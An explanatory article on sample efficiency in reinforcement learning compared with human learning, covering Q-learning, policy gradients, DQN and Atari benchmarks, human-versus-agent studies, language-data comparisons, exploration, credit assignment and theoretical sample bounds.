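# Sample efficiency in reinforcement learning and in people, and meta-learning as a way to close the gap

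## Reinforcement learning and what counts as a sample

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its own actions. The system acts, receives a number that measures how well things went, and adjusts its behaviour, without being shown the right answers. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in March 2016, learned partly in this way.

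Reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from reward, usually need far more experience than a person does to learn the same task. Researchers describe this as a difference in sample efficiency. A sample is one unit of experience from the task itself, such as a single move or a whole game. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, Plaat (2020) calls an algorithm sample efficient if it "gets the most out of every sample". Sample efficiency can be measured by how few samples a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. One proposed way to improve it is meta-learning, training a system on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly.

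### The loop of observation, action and reward

In a simple game on a strip of four squares, the program that plays, called the agent, starts on square 1, and a prize lies on square 4. The agent observes which square it is on and chooses an action, left or right. The game then moves the agent and returns a reward of 1 if it reached the prize and 0 otherwise. This cycle is called a step. An episode is one full attempt, which in this game ends when the agent reaches the prize or has taken twenty steps.

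The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. "Always go right" and "toss a coin" are both policies. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, often with later rewards counted less. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. An agent that walks straight to the prize collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. If it wastes two steps on the way, the return drops to 0.66.

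A situation's value is the return the agent can expect from there on under a given policy. Under the policy "always go right", the value of square 3 is 1, square 2 is 0.9 and square 1 is 0.81.

The agent has none of this information at the start. It can learn that the prize lies to the right only by going there, so it has to explore by sometimes trying actions that do not look best. Plaat compares an agent that fails to explore to a newcomer in a neighbourhood who memorises the first route to the supermarket and so never discovers a shorter one. A common solution is to take the best-looking action nine times out of ten and a random one otherwise.

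### Two ways to learn from a step

Q-learning keeps a running estimate, written Q(s, a), of the return that follows from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. For the strip game this is a table of six numbers, two actions for each of three squares, all of them zero at first. After every step the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

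Here r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the square where the agent has landed, and "max" picks the higher of the two estimates for that square. The bracketed term is the gap between the new evidence and the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap the update closes.

Suppose α is 0.5 and one earlier visit to the prize has raised Q(3, right) to 0.5. The agent now steps from square 2 to square 3 and receives no reward. Its entry for going right from square 2 still rises from 0 to 0 + 0.5 × [0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0] = 0.225, because the update includes the estimate for going right from square 3.

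Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Let the policy hold a preference number for each action on each square, and let it convert those numbers into probabilities, so that equal preferences give even odds. The basic update is:

θ ← θ + α G ∇ ln π(a | s)

Here θ is the full set of preference numbers, G is the return that followed the action, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to that action. The last term is the direction in which to change the numbers to make the action more probable. On square 3, with both preferences at 0, it is +0.5 for the action taken and −0.5 for the other. If the agent goes right and collects a return of 1, then with α again at 0.5, the preference for right rises to 0.25 and the preference for left falls to −0.25. This raises the probability of going right from 50% to about 62%. If the episode had run out of time with a return of 0, the rule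 would have left the preferences unchanged.

The methods also differ in whether they can reuse old samples. Q-learning can learn from a stored step more than once, whichever policy produced it. The plain policy-gradient rule needs steps from the current policy, so the agent discards its data after each update and collects more. Dalton, Frosio and Garland (2019) note in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through GPU Atari Emulation* that reusing samples this way directly improves sample efficiency.

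### From a table to a network

Six numbers are enough for four squares, but a video game needs a different method. The number of possible grey images of 84 by 84 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, is about 17,000 digits long, and any agent will see only a tiny fraction of them.

A neural network replaces the table with a function. It uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn the image into an estimate or a probability for each action. Each update changes the weights a little to move the output towards its target. Because the network uses the same weights for every image, a correction made after one screen also shifts the estimates for similar screens, including ones the agent has never seen.

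In the simplest case, the network's weights start at random. Pretraining means training the network on other data before its first sample of the target task. Large language models, for instance, learn to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing before they are used for a particular task. Their first attempt at that task is therefore far from random, but it relies on a large amount of earlier data.

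### DQN and its 200 million frames

DQN, short for deep Q-network, combined Q-learning with a neural network and had no pretraining. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tested it on 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). The network received the four most recent screens and output a Q-value for each of the game's 4 to 18 available actions. The reward was the change in score, limited to between −1 and 1. The agent began by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions fell to one in ten over the first million frames.

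DQN also stored its most recent million frames in memory and drew a random batch of 32 stored steps for each update, a technique called experience replay. It could therefore use one step of play in many updates. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance dropped severely without this memory.

DQN beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. It reached more than three quarters of a professional games tester's score on 29 games.

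Two figures for DQN's data use appear in the literature. Mnih and colleagues wrote of 50 million frames, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) and other later work give 200 million frames per game for the same kind of training. The figures describe the same amount of play in different units. DQN chose an action on every fourth frame and repeated it during the frames between, so 50 million decisions covered 200 million frames of the game. At the console's 60 frames a second, that is about 38 days of continuous play. Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network on each of the 49 games, for a total of more than five years of play.

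### Samples, computation and elapsed time

A computer can run an Atari game much faster than the console did, so DQN's 38 days of play took less time to simulate. Dalton and colleagues list the original training time as nine and a half days. Daley and Amato (2021), in *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware*, later cut a 200-million-frame experiment from 25 hours to 9 on a desktop computer with one graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many calculations at once, by organising the work better between the computer's main processor and the GPU. The number of frames did not change, so the speed-up did not improve sample efficiency.

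Elapsed time is the number of samples the agent needs divided by the number it can process per second. Computation is a separate quantity. Experience replay, for example, uses extra computation on old samples so that the agent needs fewer new ones.

Simulators that run many copies of a game at once show how much these quantities can diverge. Dalton and colleagues emulated the Atari console on a GPU, which let them run thousands of games in parallel, and timed how long agents took to reach a set score in four games. The table compares 4,800 copies on four GPUs with 120 copies on a conventional simulator. For each game, it uses the 120-copy set-up that needed the fewest frames. Training frames are those the agent learned from, a quarter of all the frames played.

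| Game (target score) | 120 copies: time | 120 copies: training frames | 4,800 copies: time | 4,800 copies: training frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault (800) | 20.2 min | 5.0 million | 7.9 min | 18.0 million |
| Asterix (1,000) | 8.1 min | 2.0 million | 2.5 min | 7.0 million |
| Ms. Pac-Man (1,500) | 14.7 min | 2.5 million | 2.4 min | 3.0 million |
| Pong (18) | 8.4 min | 1.5 million | 2.4 min | 6.0 million |

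In all four games, the larger set-up finished sooner but used more samples. In Pong, it played more than four and a half days' worth of the game in under two and a half minutes. It made about a tenth as many weight updates as the smaller one, and averaged each over 4,800 frames instead of 120. This is probably why it needed more data, since thousands of copies under one policy produce a lot of similar experience before the policy changes.

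Simulation has become much faster since. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rewrote Atari games to run entirely on a GPU, and their agents now finish 100 million steps of training from screen images in under an hour, with 2,048 copies running. When the agents receive a list of object positions in place of the image, with 8,192 copies, the same 100 million steps take less than seventeen minutes. For the online strategy game Generals.io, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 42.8 million frames a second on one GPU, from some 262,000 simultaneous games. At that rate DQN's 200 million frames would go by in about five seconds. (A frame in that paper is one game moved on by one turn, and since the program plays both sides, each frame yields two training samples.)

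Robotics researchers have taken up the same approach. According to *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026), parallel simulation lets an agent learn a robust policy in minutes instead of days. In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, Lim and Yoo (2026) trained agents that must respect safety limits and matched the performance of conventional training in much less time.

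A sample count needs a stated unit, such as steps or episodes. When thousands of copies of an environment each contribute a short stretch of play, the agent may well update its policy before any copy has finished an episode. The number of completed episodes would then be zero even though the agent had already started learning, so steps are the better unit.

Training that takes only minutes can therefore still require an enormous amount of data. This matters little when a fast and faithful simulator exists, but it matters a great deal for a physical robot, which yields one second of experience per second. Copying the robot 4,800 times would mean paying for each copy.

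### What the learner starts with

A learner's prior is what it knows or assumes about a task before its first sample of it. Mnih and colleagues describe a small prior for DQN. The design assumed that the input was an image, that the score and the number of remaining lives were available, and that there was a given number of possible actions. The agent had to discover what each action did, that the screen showed objects, and that one of them moved when the agent acted.

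Few-shot learning is learning a new concept or task from a handful of examples or attempts. People do it routinely. Someone who has seen one tuk-tuk can recognize the next, and someone who has never played Pong can usually return the ball within minutes. Even the professional tester whose scores were the benchmark for DQN practiced each game for only about two hours. People may learn this quickly because they extract more from each moment of play than DQN did, or because they did most of the learning years before they picked up the controller.

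## How sample efficiency is measured, and how far apart people and machines are

Researchers commonly measure sample efficiency by the number of samples a learner needs to reach a set level of performance, or by its score after a set number of samples.

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) used the first method, setting the threshold at a human baseline in all 57 standard Atari games. Its agent passed that threshold after 390 million frames, while the earlier Agent57 needed 78 billion. This 200-fold saving depends on the game each agent learned last. The average saving for a single game was 63-fold. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) used the second method, comparing algorithms at "a common, small amount of environment transitions".

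Comparing scores after a fixed number of steps can rank learners differently from comparing the steps they need to reach a threshold. Suppose one agent reaches 50 points in 100,000 steps and never improves further, while another has 10 points by then and 200 after ten million steps. The first has the higher score at 100,000 steps, but only the second reaches a threshold of 100 points. Some researchers therefore also report the area under the learning curve, which is larger when an agent improves early. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports it alongside the average score from the last tenth of training.

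### The human-normalised score and Atari 100k

Atari games keep score on very different scales, so researchers convert each result to a human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Random play scores 0% and the human reference scores 100%. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists reference values for Breakout of 1.7 points for random play and 30.5 for the human. An agent that earns 16.1 points is halfway between them, so it scores 50%.

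Averages of these scores can be misleading. The human reference is only 12.1 points in Boxing but 69,571 in Private Eye. An agent that scored 100 points in each would get 833% in Boxing and 0.1% in Private Eye, for a mean of 416%, despite having learned almost nothing about the second game. Papers therefore usually also report the median, or an average that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

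The "human" is usually the professional games tester from the DQN study, who had about two hours of practice on each game. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) puts the world records for 58 games on the same scale and reports a median of 4,400%. Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN, had a median of about 200% on that scale, but only 4.2% when the records were used as the 100% mark. The comparison with records is imperfect because the record holders played for hours at a stretch, while evaluations often stop an agent after 30 minutes. Still, "human-level" on Atari means the level of a capable person who is fairly new to the game. The tester is therefore a poor standard for mastery but a reasonable one for sample efficiency, because the amount of practice is known.

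*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced a budget of about the same size, now known as Atari 100k. An agent gets 100,000 steps in each of 26 games, which is 400,000 frames at four frames a step. At 60 frames a second, that is 111 minutes of play, which *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likens to the tester's two hours. DQN's 200 million frames are 500 times as many. Agents have since matched the tester on average within the budget, although *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) noted that none had yet done so in all 26 games.

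### Total and marginal sample efficiency

Total sample efficiency counts all the data a learner has ever used, while marginal sample efficiency counts only the data it needs for the next new task. The two are the same for DQN, which began every game with random weights. They are very different for an adult, who may learn a new game in minutes but has already had decades of waking experience.

Large language models also have a large total sample count but, on some tasks, a small marginal one. *Reason to Play* (2026) compared people, deep reinforcement learning agents and language models that reason before acting by how many steps they took to win each level of a set of games for the first time. The language models' step counts were close to people's, while the reinforcement learning agents needed orders of magnitude more.

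The same model can have a small marginal count when it learns from examples in its input and a much larger one when a lasting skill is trained into its weights. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay that attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons, points out that a leading language model will often pick up a new notation from one example. This is in-context learning, in which the example is in the model's input and the weights stay the same. For skills trained into the weights, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The data black hole at the center of AI* in June 2026 that developers need at least hundreds of human experts for each skill. He added that a model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each practice task, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

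### People and agents playing the same games

For *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recruited people online to play one of four Atari games that they had not played before. The researchers chose two games in which people outperform Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, and two in which Double DQN outperforms people. Frostbite had 71 players, and the other three games had 18 or 19 each. The researchers told players only which keys they could use and gave them at least 15 minutes to play.

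People beat random play within the first minute. Within 15 minutes, they reached the professional tester's level in three of the four games and were approaching it in the fourth, Amidar. In every game, they took only a few minutes to pass the score that Double DQN reached after 25 million frames. Those frames amount to 115 hours of play, at least 460 times as much as the people had. In Frostbite and Venture, people also beat the score at which Double DQN levelled off.

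The learning curves somewhat overstate people's performance, because each point shows a player's best score so far. Tsividis and colleagues called the comparison with the agent's early scores unfair, because people start with a working visual system and the network has to learn one from scratch.

The number of steps played doesn't include what people learn about a game from other sources, such as a manual, and a second experiment shows how much this can matter. New Frostbite players averaged 356 points in their first episode. Those who had first read the game's instruction manual averaged 1,848, and those who had watched a video of someone else playing for under 90 seconds averaged 1,144. Without such help, players needed about five minutes to reach 1,000 points. Blurring the birds and fish beyond recognition made no significant difference.

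In *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how much experience an agent needs to match what a person scores in 100 seconds. They had a language model write small browser games so that people and agents could play identical versions. Twenty people played eight games for 100 seconds each and were told only the controls. Agents using two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and IMPALA, then trained on the same games, starting from random weights.

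PPO, IMPALA or both matched the human average in six of the eight games, and neither did in Caveflyer or VVVVVV. PPO reached it in a Flappy Bird clone after one million steps. In CoinRun, a platform game, only IMPALA reached it, after 81 million steps. If the browser drew the usual 60 frames a second, a person saw about 6,000 frames in 100 seconds, so PPO needed roughly 170 times as many in the Flappy Bird clone and IMPALA needed roughly 13,500 times as many in CoinRun.

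These ratios probably overstate the gap. Truong and colleagues used one configuration for all the games, without tuning it for any of them, and designed the system more for speed than for sample efficiency. Their agents had no memory and saw one frame at a time, so they could not tell which way an object was moving, whereas DQN received four frames. Some participants had probably played Breakout or Flappy Bird before. The study was meant to demonstrate the software, and it is more useful for showing how much the ratio varies between games than for any one ratio.

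### Words heard and words read

For language, researchers usually compare the number of words a person encounters while growing up with the number in a model's training data. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, put rough bounds on what a child hears at 100,000 to one million words a month, or 6 to 60 million by age five. By age 20, the total is about 30 million at the low end and 400 million for someone who also reads a lot. GPT-3 was trained on 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Frank put the gap at up to five orders of magnitude for children and at least three for the most literate adults.

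Newer estimates of human input fall within those bounds. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which describes a competition to train language models on child-sized data sets, gives a range of 24 to 84 million words by age 12. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites about 350 million words by college age.

Patel assumes 2,000 words an hour, heard or read. Eighteen years contain roughly 100,000 waking hours, which gives 200 million words by adulthood. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The ratio at several points in that range, treating a word as one token, is:

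| Training tokens | Multiple of 200 million words |
|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 50,000 |
| 40 trillion | 200,000 |
| 100 trillion | 500,000 |
| 200 trillion | 1,000,000 |

Patel's summary, "close to a million fold", is therefore the top of the range. The second row is about the size of the largest training sets published for open models, which *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* puts at 15 to 40 trillion tokens. If Frank's figures for a 20-year-old replace Patel's 200 million, the range widens to between 25,000-fold and nearly seven-million-fold. The gap has grown since 2023 because training sets have grown, while the amount children hear has stayed about the same.

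None of these ratios strictly measures sample efficiency, because people and models do not end up at the same level. A leading model knows far more facts than any adult and writes in dozens of languages. The tasks also differ. Models are trained to predict the next word, and the online discussion *How does the human brain compare to deep learning on sample efficiency* points out that they are already far better at this than people, who never had to learn it. Frank noted that the tests differ too, since researchers tend to give models complex reasoning problems and children simple tasks with plenty of support.

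A fairer design gives both learners the same amount of language. Frank (2026) did this for vocabulary in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. Frank used parents' repeated reports of which words their child could say, for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. Frank also trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as many as a three-year-old has heard.

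In Frank's model of word learning, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to age raised to the power κ. If κ is 1, every word the child hears contributes equally, and doubling the child's age doubles the odds. If κ is higher, later experience counts for more. The estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 for children and clustered around 1 for language models. At 10.6, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,500.

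A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can pick up "ibex" from a single trip to the zoo. No single figure describes a child's sample efficiency, because it rises steeply with age. Frank suggests that this is because memory and processing speed mature, and because children are "learning to learn", using the language they already know to work out what new words mean. The study cannot separate these two causes, because it fitted a statistical model to existing records. It also measures children by the words they say, but language models by how well they predict each word.

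### Twenty hours of driving practice

Patel makes a similar comparison for driving. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel argues that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even when the teenager's 16 years of earlier life are counted.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports about 200 million autonomous miles for Waymo and 10 billion miles for Tesla customers using its supervised self-driving software. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, those are 6.7 million and 333 million hours. By comparison, a person is awake for about 88,000 hours in sixteen years.

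| | Compared with 20 hours of practice | Compared with 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 330,000 times as much | 76 times as much |
| Tesla | 17 million times as much | 3,800 times as much |

Including the teenager's earlier life cuts the ratio by a factor of more than 4,000. The remaining ratio for Tesla is in line with Patel's estimate of three or four orders of magnitude, but Waymo's is only about two. Both figures are rough, because a company may discard most of an uneventful motorway journey instead of training on it, and the table leaves out the billions of simulated miles that Waymo also trains on.

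### Whether sight and touch count as data

Children learn words while seeing, hearing and touching the things the words refer to, and a count of words leaves out this sensory input. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates the visual part. Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, at around 10 bits a second per fibre. The two eyes see mostly the same scene, so the second adds only about 20%. That gives 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over the 200 million seconds that a child is awake before the age of 12. A text corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits per token, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, the child has received 15 times as much data as a model trained on that corpus.

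Patel also counts sensory data, but estimates only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, far fewer than the models are trained on. The two estimates differ mainly in what they treat as a token. At 4 bits per token, the child's visual data would come to 600 trillion tokens, more than a thousand times Patel's figure. Neither conversion is clearly right, because much of what the eye sends is redundant and nobody has measured how much of it a child learns from.

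People who lack one of these senses offer a more direct test. Patel argues that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so sensory data cannot be what makes people smart. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. A deaf child can follow signs only while looking at the signer, so the child cannot overhear a conversation across the room but still becomes fluent. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who commented on the *Dissolving* essay, makes the same argument about people who are both deaf and blind. He estimates from memory that more than 99% of the brain's sensory input is visual. If so, a child blind from birth would receive less data than a large text corpus contains.

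This is good evidence that human intelligence does not depend on the volume of visual data, but weaker evidence that sensory experience is unimportant. Blind and deafblind children still handle objects, move around and get responses from other people. The volume of that input is disputed. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* suggests that the other senses together could carry about as much data as vision. A small amount of well-chosen experience may also teach more than a large amount of passive watching. Byrnes also points out that the comparison would have to include the images and video that many current models train on.

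### Replayed and imagined experience

DQN used each stored step in several updates, and some later agents also practise inside a learned simulation of the game. Atari 100k counts only steps taken in the real game. Kaiser and colleagues' agent took about 100,000 of these, but it also took 15.2 million steps in its simulation, the equivalent of nearly 12 days of play.

Byrnes objects to this when the purpose is to compare machines with people. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned from some 40 million games against itself. He argues that the 40 million games would still be an important fact about how it learns even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had played the rest "in its head". People also replay memories and imagine outcomes, but they pay less attention to their surroundings while they do, which means replay takes the place of new experience instead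 of adding to it. Another commenter asked whether the brain might run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, which Byrnes thinks implausible.

Whether to count imagined steps as well as real ones depends on the purpose of the count. For a robot whose gears wear with every attempt, real steps cost money, while imagined steps only use computation. For a comparison of learning methods, both numbers matter, because two agents that each took 100,000 real steps are not equally quick learners if one of them also needed 15 million imagined steps.

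### Whether an adult is a fair opponent for an untrained network

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* mainly argues that, unlike an untrained network, an adult who sits down at an Atari game already knows how to see. It describes the 30 hours teenagers spend learning to drive as adaptation that builds on nearly two decades of learning about the world, and on evolution before that.

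But if we count everything a child has ever seen as training data, we should also count everything the child has learned from it as performance, including walking, talking, recognising faces and making a sandwich. Spreading 16 years of experience over all those skills leaves very little for each.

Byrnes accepts that comparing 30 hours of practice with Waymo's data is "apples-and-oranges", and proposes a fairer test in which a general learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then 30 hours in a real car. He says no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person, because if one could, somebody would already have taken that much easier route. The essay's author replied that there was a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving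 experience. Two years would be far less data than the car companies have used, but still several hundred times the teenager's 30 hours. Nobody has run either experiment.

In a smaller comparison, *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, Huber and colleagues (2024) followed people and neural networks throughout a matched learning task and found that the networks needed about as much data as the people. People could apply what they had learned to new examples almost at once, whereas the networks first learned things specific to the training examples and generalised only later. However, both learned from labelled examples, which supply the right answer, rather than from rewards, which do not.

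## Why learning from reward takes so many attempts

An agent that learns from rewards alone must happen on a good action before it can learn to repeat it.

### Finding the first reward

Suppose an agent must open a lock by setting 20 switches, one after another, to left or right. It receives a reward of 1 if all 20 are correct and 0 otherwise. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, so an agent that chooses at random opens the lock about once in a million episodes, and each extra switch doubles the average number of episodes it needs.

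Neither Q-learning nor the basic policy-gradient rule learns anything from the failures. Q-learning's estimates all start at zero, so a reward of zero leaves them unchanged. The policy-gradient rule multiplies each update by the return, which is also zero. After half a million failures, both agents still choose at random. An agent that kept a list of failed combinations could avoid repeating them, but it would still need about 524,000 episodes on average, because each failed combination rules out only itself.

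The task is much easier if the episode ends at the first wrong switch and the agent can see how far it got, although random play still succeeds only once in 1,048,576 episodes. Suppose a Q-learning agent starts with every estimate at 1 instead of 0, always takes the action with the highest estimate, and does not discount later rewards. A correct choice leads to another switch with an estimate of 1, so the estimate for that choice stays at 1. A wrong choice ends the episode without reward, so its estimate falls and the agent tries the other direction next time. The agent can fail at most once per switch, so it opens the lock within 21 episodes. Researchers call this optimism because the agent treats an untried action as good until it has evidence against it.

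A video game has too many screens for a table of this kind, so the agent needs another way to tell what it has not tried. A curiosity bonus is an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It might be β/√N, where N is the number of earlier visits and β scales the bonus. Screens rarely repeat exactly, so a second network has to estimate how familiar each one is. Alternatively, the bonus can depend on how badly a network predicts the next screen, but this can reward the agent for watching random static, which stays unpredictable however long the agent looks at it.

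According to *Counteractive RL* (Korkmaz, 2026), many leading agents still explore by taking random actions because of this added complexity. Korkmaz proposes taking the action with the lowest estimated value instead. Early in training the estimates are nearly random, so this action earns about as much as any other on average. But its estimate is unusually low, so the new evidence produces a larger correction. The method improved on its baseline by 248% on Atari 100k. The theoretical argument for it holds only while the estimates are close to random.

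Demonstrations can avoid the search. An agent that sees someone open the lock once can copy the 20 choices. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games and took roughly 30 hours to catch up with a network that had imitated human players, according to Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt the program, in the interview *Building AlphaGo from scratch*. Jang took a similar shortcut by first training against an existing strong Go program. Playing against an equal opponent also helps, because an agent that wins half its games never has to search for its first success.

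### Working out which action earned the reward

After an episode of T actions with a single reward at the end, the policy-gradient rule becomes:

θ ← θ + α G [∇ ln π(a₁ | s₁) + … + ∇ ln π(a_T | s_T)]

The same return G multiplies every term, so if the episode went well, the rule makes all T actions more probable, including the useless ones and the mistakes.

Jang gives the example of two evenly matched Go programs that play 100 games of 300 moves each. One program wins 51 games to 49, and the extra win comes from a single move, the only one of the 30,000 that was better than its usual play. Training the program to repeat what it did in the games it won would reinforce that move, but also thousands of others that made no difference.

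The noise grows with the length of the episode. Suppose each episode consists of T choices, with left and right equally likely at each, and only one choice determines whether the return is 1 or 0. As in the strip game, a winning episode raises the preference for each action taken by 0.5, before the learning rate is applied. Half the episodes are wins, so the preference at the decisive choice moves by an average of 0.25 per episode, always toward the correct action. The preferences at the other T − 1 choices also move by 0.5 in a winning episode, but to the left as often as to the right.

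With 300 choices, the combined size of these random movements is typically about 6 per episode, or 24 times the useful movement. The agent has to average about 600 episodes before the random movement shrinks to the size of the useful one. With 30 choices, it needs about 60. If every step also brings its own noisy reward, the return gets noisier too, and the variance of the update grows with the square of the episode's length, which is the rate Jang gives.

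Subtracting a baseline, usually the average return, reduces the noise. In the example above, returns of 1 and 0 become +0.5 and −0.5, so the agent also learns from its losses and needs 300 episodes instead of 600. A more precise method uses a separate baseline for each situation, called its value, which is the average return from that situation. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than that average. If the agent knew all the values exactly, the 299 irrelevant choices would each have an advantage of zero, and one episode would be enough to identify the decisive choice. In practice, the agent has to learn the values from the same scarce rewards. AlphaGo avoided much of the problem by planning, since its search produced an improved move at every turn.

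Designers can also add rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. A small reward for each correct switch would turn the lock into 20 easy problems, helping with exploration as well as credit assignment. But a badly chosen bonus changes what the agent learns to do. Suppose the designer of the strip game adds 0.5 for every step to the right. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight to the prize is now worth 2.17, but stepping back and forth between the first two squares until time runs out is worth 2.31.

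One form of bonus avoids this problem:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is any score for progress that drops to zero when the episode ends. The agent earns a bonus for a step forward and loses about as much for a step back. Over an episode, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ of the starting situation, which is the same whatever the agent does, so the best policy stays the best. The designer still has to find a useful measure of progress, and for many tasks nobody has a good one.

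### How much information a pass or fail carries

The average information in a pass/fail result depends on p, the probability of passing:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A success-or-failure reward carries an average of 1 bit of information per attempt when the learner succeeds half the time. At a 1% success rate it carries about 0.08 bits, because a learner who predicts failure will almost always be right. If a teacher instead shows the learner the one correct answer, which the learner would have given with probability p, that answer carries −log₂ p bits.

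| Chance of success | Bits from a pass/fail result | Bits from seeing the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00018 | 16.6 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 |

The top row matches an example Patel gave in the interview with Jang. An untrained language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has to complete the phrase "The sky is". If it learned only from being marked right or wrong, it would need on the order of 100,000 guesses to produce "blue". In ordinary training, it sees the right word at once. Patel argues that a learner spends most of its training at low success rates, where rewards carry almost no information.

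Each random attempt at the lock yields about 0.00002 bits of information. A little over a million attempts together yield about 21 bits, slightly more than the 20 bits needed to specify the combination. A demonstration supplies those 20 bits in one episode.

A worked solution in text contains far more information than a reward does. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, estimates that typical training text contains about 1 bit of information per token. A 1,000-token solution would then contain about 1,000 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for a right-or-wrong mark at the end. However, much of that information is about wording, and a learner could solve the problem without it.

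### Why old attempts go stale

A policy-gradient update estimates how changing the current policy's weights would change its average return. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, the estimate comes from running that policy and averaging the results. The update changes the policy slightly, so an average over the old episodes no longer describes it. Methods that need fresh data for this reason are called on-policy.

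In principle, the agent can correct for the difference by weighting each old episode by how much more or less probable the new policy makes it. But this weight is the product of the probability ratios for every action in the episode, so small differences compound. If the new policy makes each of 300 actions 2% more probable, the episode's weight is 1.02³⁰⁰, or about 380. If it makes each one 2% less probable, the weight is about 0.002. A few episodes then dominate the average, which makes the estimate very noisy. Capping the weights reduces the noise but brings back some of the error they were meant to remove.

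Q-learning avoids this problem because its update depends only on what an action led to. But Jang points out that training on old positions the current policy would never reach wastes the network's capacity. In the Go project, Jang used the latest network to recompute the best moves for stored positions. This worked moderately well as long as the program might still encounter those positions. Jang adds that much of reinforcement learning has nevertheless moved towards on-policy training because it is more stable, and uses old data mainly to reduce noise.

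Stale data seems especially harmful when training language models. Atari agents learned from large stores of old play, but a language model's training can collapse because of tiny numerical differences between the software that generates its attempts and the software that trains it, according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). The essay speculates that a pretrained model's weights are already so finely adjusted that almost any systematic error makes them worse, while an untrained network has little learned ability to lose.

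### The floor with a perfect simulator

Some of the cost would remain even if exploration were free. Suppose a simulator lets the learner pick any situation and any action and see what happens next, as often as it likes. If the learner can assume nothing about how one situation resembles another, finding a near-optimal policy takes on the order of

SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

samples, where a sample is one simulated step. S is the number of situations, usually called states, and A is the number of actions available in each. γ is the discount factor. ε is how far the learned policy's expected return may fall short of the best possible one, from any starting state. Each reward is between 0 and 1.

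For a problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and an ε of 1, the formula gives 10,000 × 1,000,000 / 1 = 10¹⁰ samples, ignoring constants. The highest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so an ε of 1 means the policy may fall short by up to 1% of the maximum. At DQN's 15 decisions per second of play, collecting 10¹⁰ samples would take about 21 years.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple example to show why so many samples are needed. A state gives a reward of 1 on every step until, by chance, the rewards stop for good. With the numbers above, the chance of stopping on each step is 0.337% in one version of the task and 0.300% in another. The state is worth 75 in the first version and about 77 in the second, so a learner that must estimate its value to within 1 has to tell the two versions apart. The expected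 difference in the number of stops becomes as large as the random variation only after about 26,000 samples.

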